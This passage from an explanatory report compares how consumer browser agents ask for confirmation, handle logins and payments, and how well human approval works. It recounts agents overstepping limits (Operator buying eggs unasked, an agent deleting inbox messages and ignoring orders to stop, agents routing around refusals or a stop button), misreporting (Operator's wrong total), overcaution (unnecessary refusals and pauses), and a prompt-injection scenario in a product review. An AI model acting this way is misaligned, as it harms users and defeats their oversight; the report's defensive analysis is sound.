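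| Signing in | Takeover | Takeover, through a secure form | Confirmation, then the password manager fills in the login | 1Password can fill in the login |
| Making a purchase | Confirmation | Confirmation, or takeover if the agent can't finish | Takeover | Refusal, under the August 2026 rules |
| Sending a message | Confirmation, with watch mode in email | Confirmation if hard to reverse | Confirmation | Depends on the user's setting |
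| Creating an account | Not specified | Confirmation | Takeover | Refusal, under the August 2026 rules |
| Moving money between accounts | Refusal | Not specified | Takeover | Refusal, under the August 2026 rules |

Google is stricter about purchases than OpenAI. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when auto browse launched in January 2026, the user had to press the buy button when shopping and the post button when sharing on social media. Google also returns two other steps to the user, accepting terms of service and creating an account. Both commit the user to something, even though neither involves a payment.

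A user can't tell from Anthropic's permissions guide and safety page whether Claude would order the coffee maker. In August 2026, the guide listed purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions among the actions Claude may not take in any mode. A November version of the safety page has a shorter list of prohibitions, which leaves out purchases, and Anthropic reminds users there that they remain responsible for purchases made on their behalf. The two pages also conflict on sensitive data, which Claude may enter with explicit permission according to the guide but not at all according to the safety page.

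Neither page requires Claude to confirm every message before sending it. If the user has chosen to approve each action, Claude asks before it sends an email. Otherwise it may send the email without asking, unless an automatic check flags it.

### Who decides that a step is sensitive?

An agent can follow a rule to ask before buying something only if some part of the system recognises that the next click is a purchase. In Operator and ChatGPT agent, the model mostly did this. OpenAI trained Operator on examples of when to act, ask or refuse. A trained model can recognise a checkout page on a site that isn't on any list, but it can also miss one.

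In an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, a Washington Post journalist describes asking Operator in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, logging it in to some grocery services, and walking away from his computer. A few minutes later, he learned from his credit card app that Operator had bought eggs on Instacart. The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the price on another site, and a tip, a priority fee and other charges brought the total to $31.43, the sum recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported a total of $19.68.

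Several of Operator's safeguards could have prevented this purchase, but none did. Instacart already had his card on file, so Operator never needed him to take over and enter payment details. The agent also kept working after he left, so watch mode evidently wasn't on. The remaining safeguard was a confirmation request, which the model was supposed to send but didn't. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator made a mistake and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous requests.

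A fixed list of sites or actions is more predictable. Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain banking and medical sites, and ordinary software checks each site against a list to decide when confirmation is needed. Parker's wording reflects the difference in reliability. He writes that the agent "will require" a confirmation for listed sites, but that it "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message.

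A list of sensitive sites will probably miss some. Anthropic says it has probably not captured every site in the categories it blocks, and asks users to report the ones it missed. A small credit union or a local clinic's booking page could easily be missing from any company's list. A list of sites is also too coarse for many tasks, because reading the opening hours on a bank's website needs no protection, while a message on an ordinary forum might reveal a medical condition.

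A fixed rule is strongest when the agent lacks something it would need to proceed alone. Chrome's model has no direct access to the passwords in Google Password Manager, so it can't use a saved login for a new site until the user gives permission. The buy button has no comparable protection, so if the model fails to recognise the checkout, it can click the button like any other. Google warns that auto browse might complete a purchase without the user's permission.

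A monitor can also return control to the user, as Chrome's User Alignment Critic and Claude's action check sometimes do. OpenAI has a narrower check in ChatGPT Work's "Auto approve" setting, where ChatGPT reviews the address of each new website and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. This might stop the agent from visiting a fake version of a shop's website, but not an attack in a review on the real site.

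Finally, users can choose in settings which steps the agent returns to them. Someone who knows which accounts matter to them can make this choice better than a company can, but a setting chosen for one task also applies to later ones. Claude's "Always allow actions on this site" gives ongoing permission for a whole website, although Claude still has to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. OpenAI limits this problem in ChatGPT Work by separating permission to access a website from approval of actions there. Allowing a shop's website doesn't approve any order, so the agent should still ask before it pays.

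Pressing a stop button may not end the agent's task. Gemini Spark, a Google agent, can browse through the user's copy of Chrome or through a remote browser. If the user presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, the local browsing ends, but Spark may try to continue the task in the remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different stop button in Spark's text box.

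### How often the agents asked

OpenAI measured how reliably its agents asked for confirmation, but the results date from 2025 and concern products it has since withdrawn. Operator's model made five serious errors in 100 ordinary requests, and confirmations were meant to limit such errors. That result is consistent with a true serious error rate of about 2 to 11 percent.

OpenAI then tested the finished agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that needed it. If every task counted equally, it failed to ask in about 50 of them. In a separate test, it refused 94 percent of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to decline, such as banking transactions.

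When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, the confirmation rate on the same test rose to 94 percent, and the agent asked before every financial transaction. The egg purchase happened a few months before this change, so OpenAI may have fixed the worst of that problem, but it didn't say how many transactions the test contained.

ChatGPT agent, released that July, scored 91 percent. OpenAI also gave new figures for the older agents, 90.8 percent for the original Operator and 92.1 percent for the o3 version. By these figures, the three agents performed about equally well. Both new figures are lower than those OpenAI had published before, and it didn't explain the change. OpenAI said 91 percent understated ChatGPT agent's true rate because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test.

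An average confirmation rate also doesn't show which actions the agent took without asking. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported the rates for three critical actions separately. The agent asked for confirmation every time before it completed a financial transaction or changed who could edit a document, and 99.9 percent of the time before it sent a high-stakes message. The missed confirmations were therefore mostly for less serious actions.

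All of these figures measure recall, the share of necessary questions that the agent asked. They don't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent.

An agent may also ask the user something and not wait for a reply. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent could sometimes go ahead if the user didn't respond to a request for feedback. OpenAI says ChatGPT Work pauses until it gets the confirmation or information it needs.

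The 2026 help pages for OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Google's auto browse explain when the agents are supposed to ask for confirmation, but not how often they do. The 2025 results show that training can make an agent ask before nearly all payments in a company's own test, but they are weak evidence of how newer models behave on the open web.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

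A calculation can help decide which steps the agent should return to the user. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets a step wrong, and *L* the loss if the wrong step goes ahead. Let *r* be the probability that the agent asks the user first, and *d* the probability that the user, if asked, catches the error.

If the agent never asks, the expected loss is *pL*. Asking prevents the loss only when the agent asks and the user also catches the error, which happens with probability *rd*. The expected loss that remains is therefore:

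*pL*(1 − *rd*)

Each question also places a burden, *c*, on the user's time and attention. When the agent does ask, the question prevents an expected loss of *pLd*, so it is worth asking when *pLd* is greater than *c*. The chance *r* affects how often the user gets the benefit of a question, but not whether the question is worth asking.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an interruption takes 20 cents' worth of the user's time, the agent asks in 90 percent of cases, and the user catches 60 percent of errors.

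| Step | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss without asking | Loss averted by one question | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the contents of a cart | 5% | $0.50 | $0.025 | $0.015 | $0.01 |
| Placing a 40-dollar order | 5% | $40 | $2.00 | $1.20 | $0.92 |
| Sending a confidential email | 1% | $500 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.30 |

The agent should change the cart without asking, because the burden of a question would be over ten times its benefit. It should ask before it places the order and before it sends the email. It is much less likely to make a mistake with the email, but the user can't get a confidential email back from the wrong person.

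The loss from a mistake can differ between actions of the same type. If the shop accepts returns and a wrong order costs only $8 in postage and trouble, asking first saves an average of 24 cents, which is barely worthwhile. Sending a lunch suggestion to the wrong colleague might cause $2 of embarrassment, so asking first would save about one cent. An agent that has to ask before every email will therefore ask too often about trivial ones. OpenAI's separate category for high-stakes communications is a sensible refinement, but it requires the model to assess the stakes.

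A more accurate agent needs to ask the user less often. With the same invented numbers, asking about a non-returnable 40-dollar order stops being worthwhile once the agent makes fewer than about one error in 120 orders. Better models therefore justify removing some confirmations, but the agent still needs the user's consent, which the formula leaves out.

The result also depends heavily on *d*. If users caught only one error in ten, asking about the order would just break even. OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent, but it didn't explain how it arrived at that figure. If Operator asked 92 percent of the time, users would have had to catch about 98 percent of the errors to reduce expected loss by that much, which seems optimistic for people who are using an agent to avoid paying close attention.

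The formula also assumes that the agent is as likely to ask about a wrong step as about a right one, but the egg purchase suggests that it may ask less often about wrong steps. The user asked the agent to find eggs, and an agent that takes this as an order to buy them may also believe that it already has permission. The misunderstanding that causes the error can then also keep the agent from asking, so *r* for mistaken steps may be well below the average in OpenAI's tests.

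Attacks are harder still to fit into the calculation. An honest mistake is as likely on a step with a small possible loss as on one with a large loss, but an attacker will choose a step with a large loss and try to stop the agent from asking the user. The agent should therefore ask before steps an attacker would want, such as changing a delivery address or forwarding email, even if its ordinary error rate is very low. Something the attacker can't influence, such as a fixed rule, should also determine when the agent asks.

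### Fewer questions and automatic approval

An agent that asks too often is less useful. The journalist who bought the eggs also had Operator look for a cheaper internet plan, and found that its constant pauses to ask for information were one of its biggest limitations. Google says auto browse may mistakenly ask the user to take over when it doesn't need to. Unnecessary refusals are a related problem. When OpenAI moved Operator to o3, the rate of these refusals fell from 30 to 13 percent on its test of agent tasks, while the agent refused at least as many harmful requests as before.

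In the newer version of Claude's side panel, the "Manually approve" setting makes Claude ask before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it. If buying a 44-dollar coffee maker took 40 actions, approving each one would use 8 dollars' worth of the user's attention, at the invented rate of 20 cents per approval. Most of the approvals would be for scrolling and searching, where an error does no lasting harm.

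An agent can interrupt the user less often by asking them to approve a plan at the start. Claude's older side panel shows a plan that lists the websites Claude will use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves it, Claude works within the plan and asks only about additional sites and sensitive actions. The newer panel has dropped the plan, while Google has added one to auto browse. In April 2026, Google's instructions had the task start as soon as the user submitted the request, but by August the user first had to review a plan and click "Start Task". Reviewing a plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding, such as whether the agent should find eggs or buy them, but it can't reveal a wrong total that appears only at checkout.

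In Anthropic's "Automatically approve" mode, the default in the newer panel, the action check reviews each step and replaces most questions to the user. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. The reviews count towards the user's usage limit, so this mode uses more of it than manual approval does. A third setting, "Skip all approvals", removes the questions and the automatic check, and Anthropic recommends it only when the user completely trusts everything the task involves.

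Automatic approval changes the reason for asking the user. Operator was supposed to ask when a mistake would do serious harm, whereas Claude's check stops a step when it looks unsafe. An email to the wrong Sarah in the user's address book, or an order for two coffee makers instead of one, may look safe. The check may therefore stop many attacks but miss most ordinary mistakes, so *r* in the formula could be high for a hijacked agent and close to zero for one that is merely mistaken.

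Anthropic requires explicit permission in every mode before Claude changes permission settings, grants authorisations or enters potentially sensitive information. It also advises users to supervise Claude closely, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. This advice is sound, but it requires users to judge in advance whether a task will become consequential. Anthropic says outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the check before its release, but the guide doesn't report how often they succeeded.

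OpenAI is moving more cautiously towards asking users fewer questions about purchases. On 13 November 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for its Dots agents, initially for a limited group of Pro subscribers in the United States. Before each purchase, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. The user then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan.

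OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product categories and time periods, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Unlike a confirmation, a spending limit doesn't help users catch a wrong order, but it caps the loss if it covers total spending. If someone buys the same coffee filters every month, a monthly limit of 15 dollars could protect them better than confirmation prompts they have stopped reading.

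### Agents that get stuck

Agents sometimes hand back control because they can't continue, whether or not the step is dangerous. OpenAI designed Operator to do this when it got stuck, but the agent has to recognise that it is stuck. Futurism quoted an early user who complained that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". An agent that guesses instead of asking may fill in a form with plausible but wrong details, which is worse for the user than a task that stops.

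CAPTCHAs deliberately cause a similar interruption, and an agent that solved them would defeat the site's protection. Anthropic prohibits Claude from bypassing them. Handing a CAPTCHA to the user mainly protects the website. After the user solves it, the agent continues in the same session, and the user has learned nothing about whether the agent's next step is correct.

ChatGPT Work initially could not hand these steps to the user. In July 2026, OpenAI said the cloud browser would stop the task if a site required a login or payment, and might stop at a CAPTCHA. The agent could then return the page for the user to review. By August, OpenAI had added sign-in and let users take control of the remote browser from a phone or computer.

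The new handbacks didn't always work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer couldn't get the feature to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Sometimes the agent asked him to take over, but the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear. He had more success on an iPhone, where the agent continued after several CAPTCHA challenges on Apple's affiliate link site and collected the data he wanted.

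A failed takeover is safe in that the agent does nothing further, but it pressures the user to find another way. A user frustrated by a frozen login panel might be tempted to paste passwords or payment details into the conversation, which OpenAI tells users never to do. Handing back a login therefore protects the password only if the takeover is easier to use than the chat box.

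## How are passwords and payments kept from the agent?

A password pasted into the chat becomes part of the model's context, where a hostile page could trick the agent into passing it on. Providers therefore let the user enter it elsewhere. Operator let the user type it directly into the website, while newer designs use a password manager or a separate sign-in form. These methods can keep the password from the model, but they don't limit what the agent does once it is signed in.

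### A login by takeover

Suppose Operator had reached the login page of the shop that sells the coffee maker. The takeover would have gone like this:

1. The agent recognises the login form in a screenshot, stops, and asks the user to take over.
2. The user takes control of the remote browser. The page appears on the user's screen but runs on OpenAI's machine.
3. The user types the username and password and submits the form. OpenAI says that in this mode Operator "does not collect or screenshot" what the user enters.
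4. The shop accepts the password and sends back a session cookie, which the remote browser keeps.
5. The user returns control. The agent takes a new screenshot and carries on from whatever page is open.

The agent hasn't seen the password, but it now sees whatever the shop shows the account holder, such as a name, past orders and perhaps the last four digits of a saved card. OpenAI's statement covers only what the user enters during the takeover. If the user also corrects the delivery address before returning control, the agent doesn't see the typing but will see the new address on the order summary.

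Returning control to the agent is safest only after the login form has gone. Operator processed the page as an image, so a password left in the form would normally have appeared as dots. Agents that read the page's structure may have access to the password itself. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas and Claude in Chrome would read out a password masked by dots.

Even with OpenAI's promise, the password passes through its systems, because the remote browser has to receive the password before sending it to the shop. The user is therefore trusting OpenAI not to keep a copy. When an agent works in the user's own browser, the password can go straight from the user's computer to the website.

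Pages the agent read after login had no such special treatment. To keep OpenAI from training its models on their Operator data, users had to turn off a general ChatGPT setting. They could delete all browsing data and log out of every site with one click.

Payment by takeover works the same way. The user types a card number into the shop's form, and the agent doesn't see it. If the shop saves the card, the agent can place the next order without knowing the number, as Operator did when it bought eggs with the card that Instacart had on file.

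### Password managers and sign-in forms

A takeover requires the user to be available and to have the password at hand. When the agent needs to sign in to a site, Chrome can instead ask the user for permission and use the login saved in Google Password Manager. Parker confirms that the model "does not have direct access to stored passwords".

Password managers also give some protection against imitation websites. They normally offer a saved login only at the address where the user saved it, so a fake shop at another address isn't offered the login, even if its design has fooled the model. However, Parker's word "direct" leaves open whether the model could read the password once Chrome has put it into the page, and he doesn't say what would prevent this.

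ChatGPT Work's cloud browser can't use the passwords saved in the user's own browser. It accepted no logins until 25 August 2026, when OpenAI added sign-in for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses, and a separate review model checks the request and its destination for signs of phishing. ChatGPT then shows the user the website's address and a preview of the form. The user can inspect the live site before continuing. The user or a password manager fills in the form, and the login details go directly to the remote browser. If the site also requires a security code, the user enters that too, and the agent resumes in the signed-in session.

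OpenAI says that the model never sees the username or password, and that the company neither stores them nor uses them for training. It doesn't explicitly promise the same for security codes, but this matters less because most codes expire within minutes.

The user has to trust that the form leads to the right website. OpenAI doesn't say whether a password manager can match a login to the website's address when the form appears inside ChatGPT. If it can't, only the review model and the user's reading of the address would protect the password from an imitation site. The review model can make mistakes, and OpenAI gives no detection rate for it.

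Chrome's design therefore looks better for protecting the password, because the password doesn't have to pass through a remote browser. After login, ChatGPT Work has the usual advantage of a remote browser, which has access only to the accounts the user has signed in to there.

### What a hidden password doesn't protect

Whether the model sees the password is separate from how long the session lasts and from which later actions need approval. The three login methods differ little on the last two points:

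| Login method | Can the model see the password? | Does the session persist? | Does every later action need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover in Operator | No, according to OpenAI | Yes, until it expires or the user logs out | No, only significant actions |
| Google Password Manager in Chrome | No direct access, according to Google | Normally, like any other Chrome login | No, only sensitive actions |
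| Sign-in form in ChatGPT Work | No, according to OpenAI | Yes, until it expires or the user clears it | No, only consequential actions |

Suppose the user signs in to the shop through ChatGPT Work on Monday to order the coffee maker. On Thursday they ask the agent whether the shop has paper filters in stock. The session is still open, so no sign-in form appears, and the agent doesn't need new permission to visit the shop. A review on the filter page contains an injected instruction to look up the user's home address and post it as a public question about the product.

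None of these steps requires the password. Opening the account page doesn't commit the user to anything, so the agent would probably do it without asking. The agent should ask for confirmation before posting the question, but only if the model recognises that the post would be hard to undo. The attack could succeed even though the model never saw the password and the user had asked only about filters.

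OpenAI's Chrome extension can use the sessions that the user already has open, so nobody has to enter a password. OpenAI says ChatGPT in the desktop app may suggest switching to Chrome for this reason.

Hiding the password is still worthwhile because an attacker who hijacks the agent can't use it to log in later from another computer or try it on other sites where the user has reused it. Many services also ask for the current password before changing the password or email address, and an agent that has never seen it can't pass that check.

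Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* makes the same distinction and points out that the remaining session is on an OpenAI computer. OpenAI keeps the session so the user doesn't have to sign in for every task. This makes sense for a site the agent visits every day, but ending the session after each task would be a better default for a shop the user visits twice a year.

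Users can sign the agent out of a shop themselves by clearing the shop's data in the cloud browser's settings. If someone has already copied the session cookie, the shop may still accept it, so signing out of all devices is safer where the site offers that option.

### How ChatGPT Wallet works

A card number is harder to protect than a password because an online shop normally needs a number it can charge. A takeover hides the number from the agent but still gives it to the shop. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, gives both of them a substitute. When one of OpenAI's Dots agents buys something with Wallet, the purchase has six steps:

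1. *Card setup.* The user adds a card once through a secure form, not by typing the number into the chat. The bank may ask for a one-time verification, according to Business Today.
2. *Shopping.* The agent finds the product and takes it to the shop's checkout.
3. *Purchase summary.* The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card.
4. *Biometric approval.* The user approves the purchase with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. This creates a record of what the user authorised.
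5. *Payment token.* The card network issues a token, which is a substitute for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
6. *Merchant's checkout.* The agent pays with the token through the shop's usual checkout, and the charge goes to the real card. The agent also gives the shop the user's delivery address and contact details, according to The Indian Express.

The order can still fail after the last step. The token works with existing checkouts, but the shop's fraud checks may mistake a legitimate agent purchase for fraud and decline or cancel it, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, tells users to look for the merchant's own confirmation, because their approval alone doesn't confirm the order.

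Reports differ on how limited the token is. Business Today calls it single-use, and News' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) describes a limited-use card number specific to one transaction. In its release note, OpenAI promises only a "substitute payment credential", which could be a number that works more than once.

A thief could steal the token from the shop that receives it, or a hijacked agent might be able to send it elsewhere. If the token works only once, at one shop and for the approved total, a thief can do almost nothing with it. Without those limits, it would be more like a second card number, although the user could presumably cancel it without replacing the card.

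OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout service, introduced in September 2025, used a more clearly limited token. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry. The release note for Wallet doesn't mention a maximum amount. Merchants had to support the Instant Checkout system, and OpenAI later moved away from it.

The Instacart eggs cost far more than the total Operator reported. If the user had approved that total as a maximum and the card network had enforced it, the network would have declined the charge. A strict maximum would also block some legitimate orders, since grocery totals often change when the shop weighs the produce or replaces a missing item.

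### Which payment risks remain

Wallet reduces the risk of someone stealing the card number. A review planted to trick the agent can't make it reveal a number it doesn't have, and a thief who breaks into the shop's records won't find the real one.

It also makes an unapproved charge much less likely. In Chrome, the model has to recognise the buy button and leave it for the user to click. With Wallet, the payment needs a fingerprint or face scan, which the agent can't supply. If the system works as OpenAI describes, the agent can't pay without that scan, even if the model fails to ask the user for approval.

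This protection applies only to purchases made through Wallet. If the shop has the user's ordinary card on file and the agent is signed in there, the agent could choose the saved card at checkout. The only safeguard would then be the agent's usual request for confirmation, which depends on the model.

The fingerprint shows that the user approved the purchase, but not that the purchase was a good one. If a false review led the agent to choose a poor coffee maker, the summary would accurately show that coffee maker and its price. The agent sends the shop a delivery address, but the address isn't among the details that OpenAI says the user reviews, so an order to an old address might look correct on the approval screen. The screen itself might also mislead people.

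A deceptive seller can also take a payment that the user has approved. The seller gets the money and the user's name and home address, though not the real card number. In June 2026, Global News reported that Visa's planned payment feature for ChatGPT would let agents use cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved, which could keep out some fraudulent shops. Fortune (2026) described the same feature as working at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. OpenAI's release note for Wallet mentions no list of approved merchants, only that some websites may not support purchases by agents.

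Users keep their card's existing protections for qualifying disputes, such as those over a defective item. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that the record of each approval could help settle disputes. A user charged for something they never approved can point out that no approval was recorded, but a user who approved the wrong item will find it harder to claim that the payment was unauthorised.

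Visa told Global News that it would judge disputes over agent purchases as it usually does, by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Visa acknowledged that its approach might change for cases where both answers are yes but something still went wrong. These could include purchases where the agent misunderstood the request and the user approved its choice without reading closely.

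### Approving purchases in advance

OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, with stronger safeguards that include biometric checks and clear records, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). Spending limits are probably not available yet. Business Today reports that users can already set them, but other launch reports present them as a future feature, and OpenAI's release note describes approval before each payment.

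With advance approval, the agent would no longer hand control back to the user for the summary and the biometric check at each purchase. A hijacked agent could then spend up to the limit without further action by the user.

The value of a limit depends on what enforces it. A card network can decline any charge that takes the month's total above 15 dollars, whatever a web page has led the model to do. A limit on product categories is harder to enforce. The network can identify the type of business charging the card but usually not the goods being bought, so it could restrict the agent to grocery shops, for example, but couldn't tell coffee filters from chocolate. A rule about individual products would need the shop's cooperation or a model's judgement, and an attacker might be able to mislead the model.

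Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported in June that Visa and OpenAI did not yet know exactly how agent payments would look to users. OpenAI has since settled the first version but hasn't explained how it would enforce limits set in advance.

### What an outsider can check

Users have to trust the provider for several of these protections. They can't see whether OpenAI keeps a copy of what they type during a takeover, or whether login details bypass the model on the remote computer. They can partly test the second claim by signing in to a test account with a made-up password and asking the agent to repeat it. If the agent repeats the password, the model has seen it. If it doesn't, the test shows little, because the model may have seen the password and declined to reveal it.

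Chrome is somewhat easier to examine because it runs on the user's own computer. Google also pays researchers up to $20,000 for serious flaws that breach the security boundaries around its agent. This gives outsiders a reason to look for such flaws, but it doesn't prove that passwords are kept from the agent.

To test whether the remote browser stays signed in, the user can give the agent a second task a few days after signing in and see whether it asks for a login. Many large services also list the devices signed in to an account, so the user can check there whether the remote browser still has access.

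ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests, and website operators can check each signature against keys that OpenAI publishes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT's browser, but not that the user wanted or approved the action.

The claims about the payment token are the easiest to test independently, because the token leaves OpenAI's systems. A researcher with a Wallet account and a small test shop could buy something there and compare the number the shop receives with the number on the card. With the payment provider's agreement, the researcher could then try a second charge and a charge above the approved total. If the network declined both, that would be good evidence that the token is single-use and limited to the approved amount.

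## Does asking for approval protect the user?

A fingerprint check can prove that the user approved a payment, but not that they understood it. For most other steps, a browser agent asks only for a click. Under the expected-loss rule described earlier, the value of asking depends on how likely the user is to catch the error. Developers have published little about how likely that is. OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation, but not how often people noticed a mistake when asked.

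### What makes an approval meaningful

An approval protects the user from a harmful step only if it meets four conditions:

- *The request describes the real action.* If the agent is about to order two coffee makers and the request mentions one, even a careful user will approve the wrong order.
- *The user reads and understands it.* An accurate description does nothing for someone who clicks "Allow" out of habit or can't tell what the step will do.
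- *The approval comes from the user.* No other program should be able to click in the user's place, as a script could when it started tasks in Claude's extension.
- *The approved action is the one that runs.* A page can change between the user's click on "Approve" and the moment the browser submits the form.

A refusal also has to stop the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limit they had meant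 to set.

As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, an approval request gives the user no meaningful control if it arrives after the agent has made the consequential change or comes with the wrong evidence.

Software can make sure that the request describes the action accurately, that the click is genuine and that the approved action is the one that runs. But the user also has to read and understand the request, and most of the available research suggests that people do this unreliably.

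### Habit and fatigue

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, an effect known as habituation. Someone who has dismissed fifty harmless warnings will probably pay less attention to the next one. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research showing that security dialogs fail when people have grown used to them or misunderstand them, and work better when they are clear, specific and accurate.

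Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from programmers. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who review code written by agents. Their approvals rose while their comments on individual lines fell by 28 percent, and the two changes tended to go together. The reviewers may have learned that the code was good. The paper argues that habituation is more likely, because reviewers who had only gained trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument isn't conclusive, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

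Past approvals are a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or feel pressure to finish, and that this is a problem for systems that use past decisions to predict future ones. Such a system could learn to stop asking for approval because a tired user kept granting it.

Many people avoid approval fatigue by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

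A shopper who sees one confirmation per order will probably get used to the prompts more slowly than a programmer who sees hundreds in a session. However, Claude's "Manually approve" setting requires approval before every action, so its users' experience is closer to the programmer's. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

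### Approving an agent's everyday actions

Yan ran an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls "overreach".

One group approved or refused each of the agent's actions. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. For each category, they could let the agent go ahead, require it to ask, or forbid the action.

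The people who set rules had the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. The margins of error are wide, but both differences are statistically reliable. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the simulated day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, so the rules themselves did little harm.

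These figures also allow a rough estimate of how well approval works. At four rules per person, 140 rules correspond to 35 people, who faced 245 overreach actions in total. About 60 percent of those actions went through, so the reported difference implies that about 40 percent went through in the group asked to approve every action. Asking each time therefore stopped more than half of the overreach, but it took 18 prompts.

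Yan compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people who had set rules approved more. They may have assumed that anything still reaching them had already passed a check. The participants also had none of their own money or messages at stake, which may have made them less careful than in real life, although people who know they are in a study may also pay more attention than usual.

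### Supervising Operator

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing how people supervise a consumer browser agent. Its 22 participants each completed eight web tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others. Every task contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice they might not otherwise make. Participants supervised Operator by watching recordings of it, letting the recording run to approve an action or skipping ahead to refuse it.

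Supervision helped with some dark patterns much more than with others. These are the shares of participants who avoided five of the harder ones:

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

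Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the risk in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that the risk fell in ten, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so one person can shift it by around nine points.

Part of the improvement came from participants' caution. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, which had no consequences for them in the study but would leave a real errand unfinished. The study also compared them with people working alone rather than with Operator working alone, so the agent may account for some of the improvement.

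The most encouraging result for confirmations is that participants almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked for approval, for example before placing an order. Otherwise, they tended to accept its choices. They focused on the path the agent had taken, and one said of a product it had picked, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Someone buying a coffee maker might catch a wrong total at checkout but never learn that there was a better machine further down the results page.

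### Noticing errors and attacks

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a browser, shows a log of its steps, and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first of the paper's three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for several tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants working with the agent got the wrong result for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass.

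In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant was paying attention to the log and believed it.

Another 12 people tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate improvement in accuracy. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an approval screen by how confident it makes users feel.

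In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people supervising a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent produced code with a hidden defect that still passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks they failed, compared with 10.8 minutes when they succeeded.

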